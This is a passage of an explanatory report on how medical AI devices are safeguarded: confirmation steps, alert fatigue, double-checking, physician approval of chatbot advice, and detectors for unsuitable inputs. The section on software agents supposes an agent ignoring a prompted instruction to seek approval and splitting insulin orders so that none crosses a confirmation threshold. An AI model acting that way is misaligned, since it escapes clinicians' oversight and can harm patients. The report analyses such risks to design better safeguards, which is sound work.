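A click is the form of confirmation that requires the least effort and is easiest to perform without thinking, as the Therac-25 operators did when they kept pressing the key to proceed. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls this a soft stop. A hard stop blocks the order or allows it only after a substantial extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist. It stops every output beyond the limit, including correct ones, so its safety depends on how quickly someone can release an order the patient needs.

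Re-entering a dose shows that the nurse has read it. If the model's dose is wrong, a nurse who reads "40 units" and types "40" confirms the error. Asking the nurse to calculate the dose from the patient's weight and the ward's protocol would take longer, but it would provide an independent check on the model.

An independent measurement checks the data the model used. If the insulin adviser recommends 40 units because of a faulty glucose reading, a new fingerstick test will expose the fault. The test won't catch the error if the reading was right and the model miscalculated the dose.

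A delay is the weakest form and, strictly speaking, isn't a confirmation step at all, because the output takes effect if nobody responds.

### Choosing what to confirm

A check is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × s × c > k

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, s is the harm expected if a wrong output reaches the patient, and c is the chance that the check catches the error. The burden of the check, k, must be in the same units as s. It includes the clinician's time and any harm to patients whose correct treatment the check delays.

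A model's confidence score is at best an estimate of p. Suppose the insulin adviser is 90% confident in a dose of 4 units and 99% confident in a dose of 60 units, and that the chance of injury from a wrong dose is 0.1% for the small dose and 50% for the large one. The expected harm is then 10% × 0.1% = 0.01% for the small dose and 1% × 50% = 0.5% for the large one, 50 times as much. A device that required confirmation only when confidence fell below 95% would release the 60-unit dose without confirmation while requiring it for the 4-unit dose.

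The score can also be badly wrong. If someone has entered a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, the model may give an overdose a very high score. A simple rule outside the model can still check the size of the dose. In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA similarly says that the probability of user errors is very difficult to determine, so severity is the more meaningful guide to which ones need a design change.

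A practical rule for requiring confirmation starts with the outputs that could do the most harm, then narrows them down by how likely that harm is. Severity can't be the only criterion, because almost any insulin dose could be fatal to some patient. The rule should also account for the individual patient, since 15 units may be routine for one person and dangerous for a frail one with failing kidneys.

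In the hypothetical insulin example, 400 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are for large doses, and these include 40 of the 50 dangerous overdoses. The table compares confirming only those 400 with confirming all 10,000, on the assumption that nurses pay much less attention when they have 25 times as many checks to do.

| Monthly result (invented figures) | No confirmation | Large doses only | Every dose |
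|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous overdoses checked | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of those caught | – | 70% | 20% |
| Overdoses that reach patients | 50 | 22 | 40 |
| Patients harmed | 10 | 4.4 | 8 |

If nurses check only large doses, 22 overdoses reach patients, because the nurses miss 12 of them and the other 10 fall below the threshold for checking. At two minutes per check, this takes the nurses about 13 hours a month, compared with 333 hours for checking every dose.

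The rule gives the same answer for individual checks. Among large doses, p is 40/400 = 10%, so each check prevents 10% × 20% × 70% = 0.014 injuries, or one for every 71 checks. Among the other 9,600, p is about 0.1%. Even if nurses caught 70% of the errors, preventing one injury would take nearly 6,900 checks. If the delay from each check injured one patient in 1,000, checking the large doses would be worthwhile, but checking the others would do more harm than good.

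Leaving delays aside, the comparison depends on how far nurses' attention falls when they have to confirm every dose. Confirming every dose would catch more overdoses than confirming only the large ones if nurses caught more than 56% of the 50 overdoses. If they still caught 70%, 15 overdoses would get through and three patients would be harmed.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many unimportant ones. Most of the evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier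 meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

Overriding an alert can be appropriate. A doctor may know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. Some alerts are also faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Estimates of the share of overrides that are inappropriate range from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

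Injuries would be a better measure, but few studies have counted them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the review found no significant reduction in harmful interactions or deaths. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

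Infusion pumps offer a comparison between soft and hard stops. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Its authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer. The pumps issued about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions run with the safety software on. Nurses overrode 92.9% of alerts for exceeding a soft limit and 97.8% of those for a large change in rate.

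Hard limits produced only about one alert in 13 but 68% of the "good catches", the study's term for alerts that led to reprogramming. The 68% is weak evidence that hard limits prevent harm, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, since nurses couldn't override it, and had no data on whether the original settings would have hurt anyone. Nurses could also use the pump's basic mode, which has no such limits, and did so for about 4% of all infusions.

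An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai used three strengths of confirmation at once. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, report what happened to 123,914 prescriptions that rule-based software flagged as inappropriate in 2024:

| Step | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
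|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory stop | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The strength of the step probably doesn't explain all of this steep gradient, because the three levels covered different kinds of problem, and the kind of problem clearly mattered. The hospital stopped 67.8% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged for a wrong indication, where the drug didn't match the recorded diagnosis. A dose is easier to verify and correct than a judgement about whether a drug suits a patient.

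Doctors could usually proceed with a flagged prescription by giving a reason, and the system stopped only 3% of these prescriptions. If a pharmacist was online, they could review the reason, but the prescription went ahead if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out.

Frequent alerts can still be effective if they are relevant. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists corrected the dosing rule for a nasal spray used by children. The software had flagged two to four of these prescriptions a month, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this problem, even though these made up one in seven of all flags.

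### A hard stop that delayed treatment

The best-known trial of a hard stop tested it on the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking the two together greatly increases the risk of bleeding. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues published the trial in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes it. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a near-hard stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

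The near-hard stop blocked the second drug and showed a message that the combination was prohibited except in urgent need. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They recorded that reason only seven times.

After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. In the comparison group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, which suggests that even a near-hard stop can become less effective as clinicians get used to it.

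The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four of the 52 patients involved in near-hard-stop alerts had missed or waited for treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the missed or delayed treatment could have caused.

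The same board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, because the alert's benefit seemed so certain. The trial didn't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm, since nobody counted how many bleeds the alert prevented. It does show that k can include serious clinical risk as well as clinicians' time.

The insulin adviser would create the same danger if it blocked a large dose for a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously high. The designer needs to know who can release the dose overnight and how long that takes. Before launch, the manufacturer could run the trigger on past records and count how many correct, urgent doses it would have delayed.

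### Double-checking by a second clinician

Hospitals already have two nurses verify the patient, drug and dose before one of them gives some high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" checking, in which the second nurse already has the first nurse's answer in mind. A signature in the record doesn't show which kind took place. The review lists obstacles to double-checking, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

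The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is weak. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers questioned the clinical importance of this 29% reduction, because avoiding one error takes more than 1,100 second checks and many medication errors cause no injury. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a later systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review hadn't defined or measured whether nurses checked independently, so a good double-check may work better than the average suggests.

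Staff often skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and just under half checked the dose. They still detected or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, so much of the protection came from ordinary care during the task.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborns, seems to contradict the advice to confirm only high-consequence outputs, but selective checking may not have caused the difference it found. Units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units where a second nurse checked every drug. However, units with no second check didn't differ clearly from those that checked every drug, so selective checking would have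 to be worse than no checking to explain the result. Units with frequent errors may instead have introduced checks in response, or may record their errors more thoroughly.

A second nurse who sees "software recommends 40 units, first nurse agrees" is strongly primed to agree. Having the second nurse work out the dose before seeing either answer would avoid this, and the software could release the order only if the nurse's dose was close to its own. This is practical for 400 doses a month but probably not for 10,000.

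### When a fingerstick stopped being necessary

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. At first, users were supposed to use it to follow trends and to confirm a reading with a fingerstick test before acting on it. In 2016, Dexcom asked the FDA to drop this requirement for its G5 monitor. The request shows what evidence a regulator may accept before it lets users skip an independent measurement.

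Dexcom's glucose monitors had become considerably more accurate. *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Mullally, 2016), an FDA presentation to an advisory panel, reports that readings from the company's 2006 monitor differed from the true value by an average of 26%, compared with 9% for the G5 and 5% to 9% for fingerstick meters.

Accuracy was worse than the average at low blood sugar, where a falsely high reading is especially dangerous because it can lead someone to inject insulin. In trials with 50 adults and 79 children, the FDA counted readings as close if they were within 20% of the true value, or within 15 mg/dL for readings below 80 mg/dL. Between 40 and 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, 89% of adults' readings but only 54% of children's were close. Fingerstick meters typically achieve 95% or better. In the same range, none of the adults' readings and only 3%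 of the children's were more than 40 mg/dL too high.

Dexcom used computer simulations to estimate how these errors would affect patients. One modeled a single mealtime insulin dose for 50,000 virtual patients. Using the monitor alone raised the risk of low blood sugar when glucose was rising fast, but the monitor's alerts largely offset this increase. The simulation assumed that every timely alert prevented low blood sugar, which is optimistic given the evidence on alert fatigue.

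The other simulation followed 10,000 virtual adults and 10,000 virtual children for two weeks. With the monitor, they had more episodes of low blood sugar but spent less total time in them. The improvement depended on optional low-glucose alerts.

Dexcom also tested how people used the monitor. Some participants said that if they woke with symptoms of low blood sugar and the monitor's reading didn't match, they would trust the monitor and go back to sleep. Others would have used a reading that lacked its trend arrow. Training reduced some of these risks. Dexcom ran no large trial of health outcomes, and Mullally called the value of such a trial unclear.

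The panel voted 8–2 that the new use was safe and 9–1 that it was effective, according to diaTribe's *FDA Approves Dexcom G5 CGM Insulin Dosing*. The FDA approved it nearly five months later. AJMC's *FDA Approves Dosing for Dexcom G5 CGM* reports that dozens of witnesses had told the panel that people were already using the G5 this way.

This testimony matters because the monitor had always displayed the reading whether or not the user had done the fingerstick. The requirement was therefore information for safety, and it prevented little harm among people who ignored it. In the trigger rule, p had fallen, c was low for many users, and k was the burden of several extra finger pricks a day. Users still had to calibrate the sensor with two fingersticks a day, so an independent measurement continued to correct the device without being required before each dose.

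An AI device maker could follow the same process before removing a confirmation step. The children's results are a reason to report accuracy separately for the most dangerous outputs and the most vulnerable patients.

### Approving a chatbot's advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of Google's AMIE chatbot that withholds its advice until a physician approves it. The version that doctors supervised live in Boston did not withhold its advice in this way.

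Guardrailed AMIE takes the patient's history while a second AI agent screens each of its replies for individual medical advice and can rewrite it up to three times. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them if necessary, and sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this hours later, so one person can supervise many conversations.

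In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Guardrailed AMIE avoided individual advice in 90% of the conversations, about the same share as nurse practitioners and physician assistants under the same restriction. In the other 10%, the patient received some individual advice before a physician had approved it.

The overseeing physicians approved the AI's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. They didn't know whether a person or the AI had drafted it, and they approved the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so special trust in AI doesn't explain the high rate.

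The combined system's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for early-career physicians, all with the same oversight. The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because few normally work under such restrictions.

The physicians' edits contributed little to this result. In 93.3% of scenarios, their changes to AMIE's work failed to improve the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. Independent evaluators also found that the physicians hadn't edited most of the notes appropriately. The leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 scenarios, but physicians withheld only four messages, so they probably approved several messages with a wrong leading diagnosis.

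The physicians also relied on the questions the AI had asked. Guardrailed AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians. But a physician reading the transcript has to notice any question the AI didn't ask, and can't examine the patient without arranging another consultation.

Physicians' reviews took about 40% less time than full text consultations had in an earlier study. This saving is possible because the physician puts moderate effort into approving every case. A trigger based on severity could vary that effort, with a quick review for a mild rash and a mandatory follow-up call for chest pain.

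### Confirming orders placed by software agents

A software agent carries out a series of steps with other programs, such as reading a patient's record, ordering a blood test and then ordering a drug. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asked in its August 2026 discussion paper whether such systems need extra oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. The agency's examples of functions that take action include starting a clinical order set, a bundle of orders that take effect together (Mondaq, 2026).

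If a clinician had to approve every step, the agent would generate too many requests, the same problem that made prescribing alerts ineffective. The trigger rule suggests letting the agent read records and order routine blood tests by itself, but requiring confirmation before it orders insulin, stops a heart drug or does anything else that is hard to reverse.

A clinician must confirm each high-consequence step once its details are known, even if they approved the whole plan at the start. For example, if an agent proposes to measure glucose and then give insulin "as needed", the clinician can't judge the dose until the result arrives. The confirmation should show the exact order as it stands in the ordering system, because the agent's summary could leave out or misstate the detail that is wrong. Any later change to the order should cancel the approval.

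A trigger that checks each order separately can also miss a danger that builds up over several orders. If the insulin software requires confirmation above 20 units, an agent could place three orders of 15 units within an hour and deliver 45 without anyone's approval. It could do this without trying to evade the limit, by responding three times to the same high reading. The trigger should therefore count the total dose over a period, including doses that people have ordered.

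The ordering system has to enforce the confirmation step, because an agent may not follow a prompt instruction to ask for approval. Vedadi and colleagues added their screening agent because they considered instructions alone an insufficient safeguard. If the AI's account can only draft insulin orders and a clinician's account must release them, a model failure can't bypass confirmation.

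## Recognising inputs the device was not designed for

An input check stops the model from running on a case it can't handle, so it acts earlier than a confirmation step, which acts on the device's output. An out-of-design input falls outside the patients, equipment, formats or conditions the maker designed and tested the device for. Most models will process such an input anyway. For example, the head-scan software would still calculate a score for bleeding in the brain if it were given a knee scan.

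To make a device refuse inputs it was not designed for, the maker needs a written description of the inputs it supports. Mohseni and colleagues point out that developers generally can't write a formal specification for a trained model, as they can for ordinary code, and that a common substitute is to specify the training data. But the training data may include cases the maker never meant to support and lack some that the maker did mean to support.

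### Five kinds of problem

"Bad input" covers several different problems, and a check that finds one may be useless against another.

| Problem | Example for the insulin adviser | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or missing data | A weight in pounds entered as kilograms; a missing kidney result | Earlier records; a check for empty fields |
| An input the specification excludes | A child, when the device is for adults | The date of birth |
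| A poor-quality input | Blood taken from an arm that was receiving a glucose drip | An implausible jump from the previous reading |
| An out-of-distribution input | An adult in a rare metabolic crisis | Distance from the training data |
| An ordinary but difficult case | An adult whose blood sugar swings from hour to hour | Disagreement between several models |

The weight error shows why statistical methods can't detect every unsuitable input. A woman who weighs 50 kg weighs 110 pounds. If someone enters 110 in the kilogram field, the number doesn't look unusual, because 110 kg is a common weight for a hospital patient. The model then recommends a dose for someone more than twice her weight.

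Missing data can go unnoticed in a similar way. Many programs fill an empty field with the average value before running the model. For a patient with failing kidneys, this replaces an unknown result with a reassuring one. The check for empty fields therefore has to run before the program fills them.

A child's record may resemble the training data if those data accidentally included some teenagers. The specification still excludes the child, because the maker tested the device only on adults. The patient in metabolic crisis is an adult, so the specification allows the input, but the training data contain nothing like it.

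The adult with unstable glucose is neither excluded nor unfamiliar. The training data may include hundreds of similar patients whose next glucose reading was also hard to predict. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would correctly accept this patient's data, but the recommendation could still be badly wrong.

### Rules and quality classifiers

Fixed rules should run first because they need the fewest resources and are the most predictable checks. The insulin adviser could refuse to run if the patient is under 18, if there is no kidney result from the past two days, or if the weight has no unit. It could also compare each new weight with the last one, since a ratio close to 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram, almost certainly means a mistake in units. The head-scan software could check details stored with each image file, such as the body part, scanner model and slice thickness.

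Engineers can test rules like these thoroughly, and each rejection comes with a reason that staff can act on, such as "no kidney result since Monday". But rules cover only the problems someone foresaw, and they depend on correct records. If a technician labels a knee scan as a head scan, a rule that checks the label will accept it.

A quality classifier is a second, usually smaller model that checks the image itself, after training on examples of suitable and unsuitable inputs. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested two such models on 61,143 images. The task was to separate standard colour photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and other kinds of eye image.

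One detector was a neural network, and the other used 39 simple measurements, such as how circular the bright area was and whether the corners were dark. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsuitable input a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen suitable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simpler model needed as little as 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

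Recognising the wrong kind of image can therefore be easy, at least when the training data include similar wrong images. VUNO's external test used skin photographs and bowel endoscopy images, and both kinds also appeared in training. A model can miss wrong images that are unlike those in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model then classed bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

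### Statistical detectors

Statistical detectors measure how unusual an input is, to catch problems nobody foresaw. Most reuse the diagnostic model. A neural network turns a scan into a list of numbers, called features, and then turns the features into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The head-scan software has two logits, one for "bleed" and one for "no bleed".

**Maximum softmax probability** uses the model's confidence. The softmax function converts the logits f_c(x) for an input x into probabilities that add up to 1:

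p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

MSP(x) = max over c of p_c(x)

The detector rejects x if MSP(x) is low. This assumes that the model will be unsure about unfamiliar inputs.

**The energy score** uses the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T)

T is a constant, often 1. The detector rejects x if the energy is high. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce low logits for every answer. Suppose one scan has logits of 12 and 8 and another has 4 and 0. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 98.2%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. With T = 1, their energies are −12.02 and −4.02, so an energy threshold between these values would reject only the second scan, while no softmax threshold could separate the two.

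**The Mahalanobis distance** uses the features. Let e(x) be the features of x, μ_c the average features of training cases with answer c, and S the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The squared distance is

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The detector rejects x if D(x) is large. It relies on the training cases for each answer forming a roughly Gaussian cloud and on unfamiliar inputs falling outside every cloud.

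The covariance matrix lets the detector flag unusual combinations. Suppose height and weight are the only features and have a correlation of 0.8. D is 4.4 for a patient two standard deviations above average in both, but 40 for a patient two standard deviations above average in weight and two below in height. This detector might therefore flag the weight error in a short patient but miss it in a tall one.

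### Setting the threshold

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. A developer usually runs the detector on suitable cases kept out of training and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. This method requires no examples of unsuitable inputs and fixes the specificity at 95%, but the sensitivity remains unknown until someone tests the detector on inputs it should reject.

A model with a high AUROC can still misclassify inputs if its threshold is badly set. At one image resolution, VUNO's simpler model had an AUROC of 1.000 on external images but misclassified about 1.5% of them (some 230 images). Its scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

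The usefulness of a rejection also depends on how common unsuitable inputs are. Suppose that the insulin adviser receives 10,000 inputs a month, 200 of which it was not designed for, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Monthly inputs (invented figures) | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of design | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Suitable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
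| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 rejections, about 27%, are correct. The detector still reduces out-of-design inputs from 2% to 0.2% of the inputs that reach the model. But staff who find that nearly three-quarters of rejections are mistaken may work around them, as doctors do with prescribing alerts.

Running rules first can make the device safer while making the detector look worse. Suppose rules catch 150 of the 200 unsuitable inputs without rejecting any suitable ones. If the detector catches 90% of the other 50, only five get through, compared with 20 before. However, only 45 of the detector's 535 rejections, or 8%, are now correct.

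The improvement depends on the two checks missing different inputs. If the detector's 20 misses were all among the 50 that the rules can't catch, all 20 would still get through after the rules were added. A maker should therefore measure the detector on the inputs that pass the rules, not on a test set full of knee scans and empty fields.

### How detectors perform on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, *OpenMIBOOD*, testing 24 detectors on 14 datasets. They trained one model to classify cells in microscope images, one to identify instruments in gallbladder surgery, and one to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. They then gave the detectors images that differed from the training data to varying degrees.

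"Near" images resembled the training images but differed in an important way, such as showing a stroke or tumour instead of Alzheimer's disease. Gutbrod and colleagues ranked the detectors by their results on near images because these are the most likely to cause an unnoticed misdiagnosis. The last column below shows how many of the 200 unsuitable inputs in the insulin example each detector would catch if it matched its average result, with the threshold set to pass 95% of suitable inputs. Rejecting 5% of inputs at random would catch 10 of the 200.

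| Detector | Average AUROC | Unsuitable images accepted | Caught out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.488 | 92.3% | 15 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.532 | 91.7% | 17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.786 | 51.3% | 97 |
| ViM, which combines features and logits | 0.807 | 48.8% | 102 |
| Mahalanobis distance across all layers | 0.961 | 12.0% | 176 |

The detectors that rely on the model's confidence did little better than chance. In the surgery benchmark, the model's average confidence was 79% when it identified a grasper in familiar images, but 94% when it wrongly gave that label to instruments in robotic operations on pigs. A threshold on confidence would therefore reject the familiar images first.

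The detector in the last row looks far better, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its result may be misleading. It measures distance at every layer of the network, including early layers that respond to basic colours and edges, so it is good at detecting a different scanner or stain. It separated microscope images almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. In a hospital, it could therefore reject images because of a harmless change of equipment, yet accept images of an unfamiliar disease.

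Performance also varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. ViM had an AUROC of 0.984 on near images in the brain benchmark but 0.627 on the microscope images. In the surgery benchmark, it reached only 0.553 on images from eye surgery and bowel endoscopy, which are entirely different fields. VUNO's models detected obviously wrong images almost perfectly because they had trained on similar ones. A detector built around a diagnostic model may have no such training examples.

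Small tests can make an input check look more dependable than it is. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a check tested on 50 brain MRI images and 50 unsuitable ones, such as photographs and X-rays. A check that missed 5% of unsuitable images would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 50. The paper acknowledges that the test also left out harder cases, including brain CT scans and MRI images with artefacts.

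### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't find all the wrong answers, because models also make errors on familiar images. It could also flag images that the model reads correctly. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, every image from it may differ slightly from the training data, yet the model may read most of them correctly.

Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared the task of recognising unfamiliar scans with that of identifying poor segmentations (outlines of structures, such as tumours, in a scan). The Mahalanobis distance was the best method for the first task on most of their datasets, but it was not among the best for the second.

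The most reliable method for that was to train five networks from different random starting points and measure how much their outlines agreed. For two outlines A and B, the usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels score 0.8. The method averages this score over all pairs of networks and flags the scan if the average is low. The insulin adviser could similarly run five models and flag the case if their recommended doses differed widely, such as 8, 9, 8, 22 and 10 units. That might identify the unstable adult, whom a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss.

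Networks can agree and still be wrong. In one kidney scan, all the networks outlined the same wrong region, so the method gave no warning. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. The physicians and the AI assistant in the Spanish consultation study also often made the same mistakes.

Research from 2026 also treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors as separate problems. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did poorly at predicting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, as happens in use, and notes that few researchers do so. For a medical device, such a test would show how many harmful outputs get past all the checks combined, which the AUROC of a single detector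 can't show.

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can also be the wrong goal. If images from a new scanner are slightly noisier, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that reads them correctly to one that rejects them. The two aims can conflict. In one of their experiments, training a model to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images helped it detect most kinds, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

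### Theoretical limits

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because a diagnostic model learns only the features that separate its own categories. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Head-scan software trained only to find bleeding might likewise produce similar features for a healthy brain and one with a rare infection.

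#### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

A generative model learns the distribution of the training data, p(x), so a detector could reject any input to which the model assigns a low probability. But studies cited by Li and colleagues, including one by Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that such models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to familiar data.

Part of the explanation is that p(x) measures how common an input is among suitable cases. The detector needs to know how much more likely the input is to have come from somewhere else, which depends on the ratio

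p(x | unsuitable) / p(x | suitable)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and has mean 0 for suitable inputs and mean 2 for unsuitable ones. Readings of 1 and −1 are equally likely among suitable inputs, so a perfect model of p(x) gives them the same score. But the ratio of the unsuitable density to the suitable density is exp(2x − 2), which is 1 for a reading of 1 and 0.018 for a reading of −1. The ratio is about 55 times as high for the reading of 1, and no amount of further data on suitable inputs would reveal this difference.

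#### When detection is learnable

A detector usually has to learn to recognise unsuitable inputs from suitable ones alone. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no method can do this in general, even under fairly strict assumptions. If suitable and unsuitable inputs can look identical, no rule will separate them perfectly. Even if they never overlap, a finite set of examples doesn't show where the boundary lies.

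In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened part of this result by disproving one of the 2022 paper's conjectures. They showed that detection can remain impossible for non-overlapping groups even with no limit on how many examples the method may use. They also found conditions under which detection is possible. If suitable and unsuitable inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart, a detector can safely accept anything within τ of a known suitable example. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all suitable inputs. If the suitable inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

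These conditions help to explain why detectors do well on some tasks and badly on others. There is a wide gap between a retinal photograph and a chest X-ray, but none between a patient aged 17 years and 11 months and one who has just turned 18, because the specification's age limit doesn't correspond to a physical change. A statistical detector can't learn this limit from adults' records, but a rule that checks the date of birth can enforce it exactly.

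### What incident reports and recalls show

Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, received at least 266 reports about 25 machine-learning devices. Problems with the data that the device acquired account for 82% of them. Most of these reports describe broken machinery, so the figure is not a strong argument for input checks.

In 203 of the 218 data problems, the device captured no data, for example because a scan stopped midway or a part came loose. Most of these reports concern a single model of mammography machine. The other 15 involve captured data that contained faults, such as artefacts or missing parts of an image. Another 11 reports describe mistakes in entering data, choosing settings or positioning patients, and seven describe uses that the instructions ruled out. These last three groups total 33 reports, or about 12%, and input checks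 could have prevented only some of them.

Mistakes by users were rarer than device faults but more often harmful. People were harmed in 10 of the 18 reports about use (56%), compared with 13% of those about device problems.

In five of these reports, a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, but the rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack. Checking the recording wouldn't have helped, because the recording may have been good and the users were relying on it to answer a question the device wasn't designed for.

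MAUDE probably undercounts the failures that statistical detectors are meant to prevent, because a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar scan, unlike a loose part, may look like any other result. Its event labels can also be misleading. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a glucose monitor with 231 reported malfunctions, many of which were attributed to users in the reports. One user inserted an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false negative result. A meter that could read the expiry date could have rejected the cartridge.

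Recall studies are also hard to interpret. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, possibly because their makers knew less about which inputs the devices could handle, but the study didn't test this explanation.

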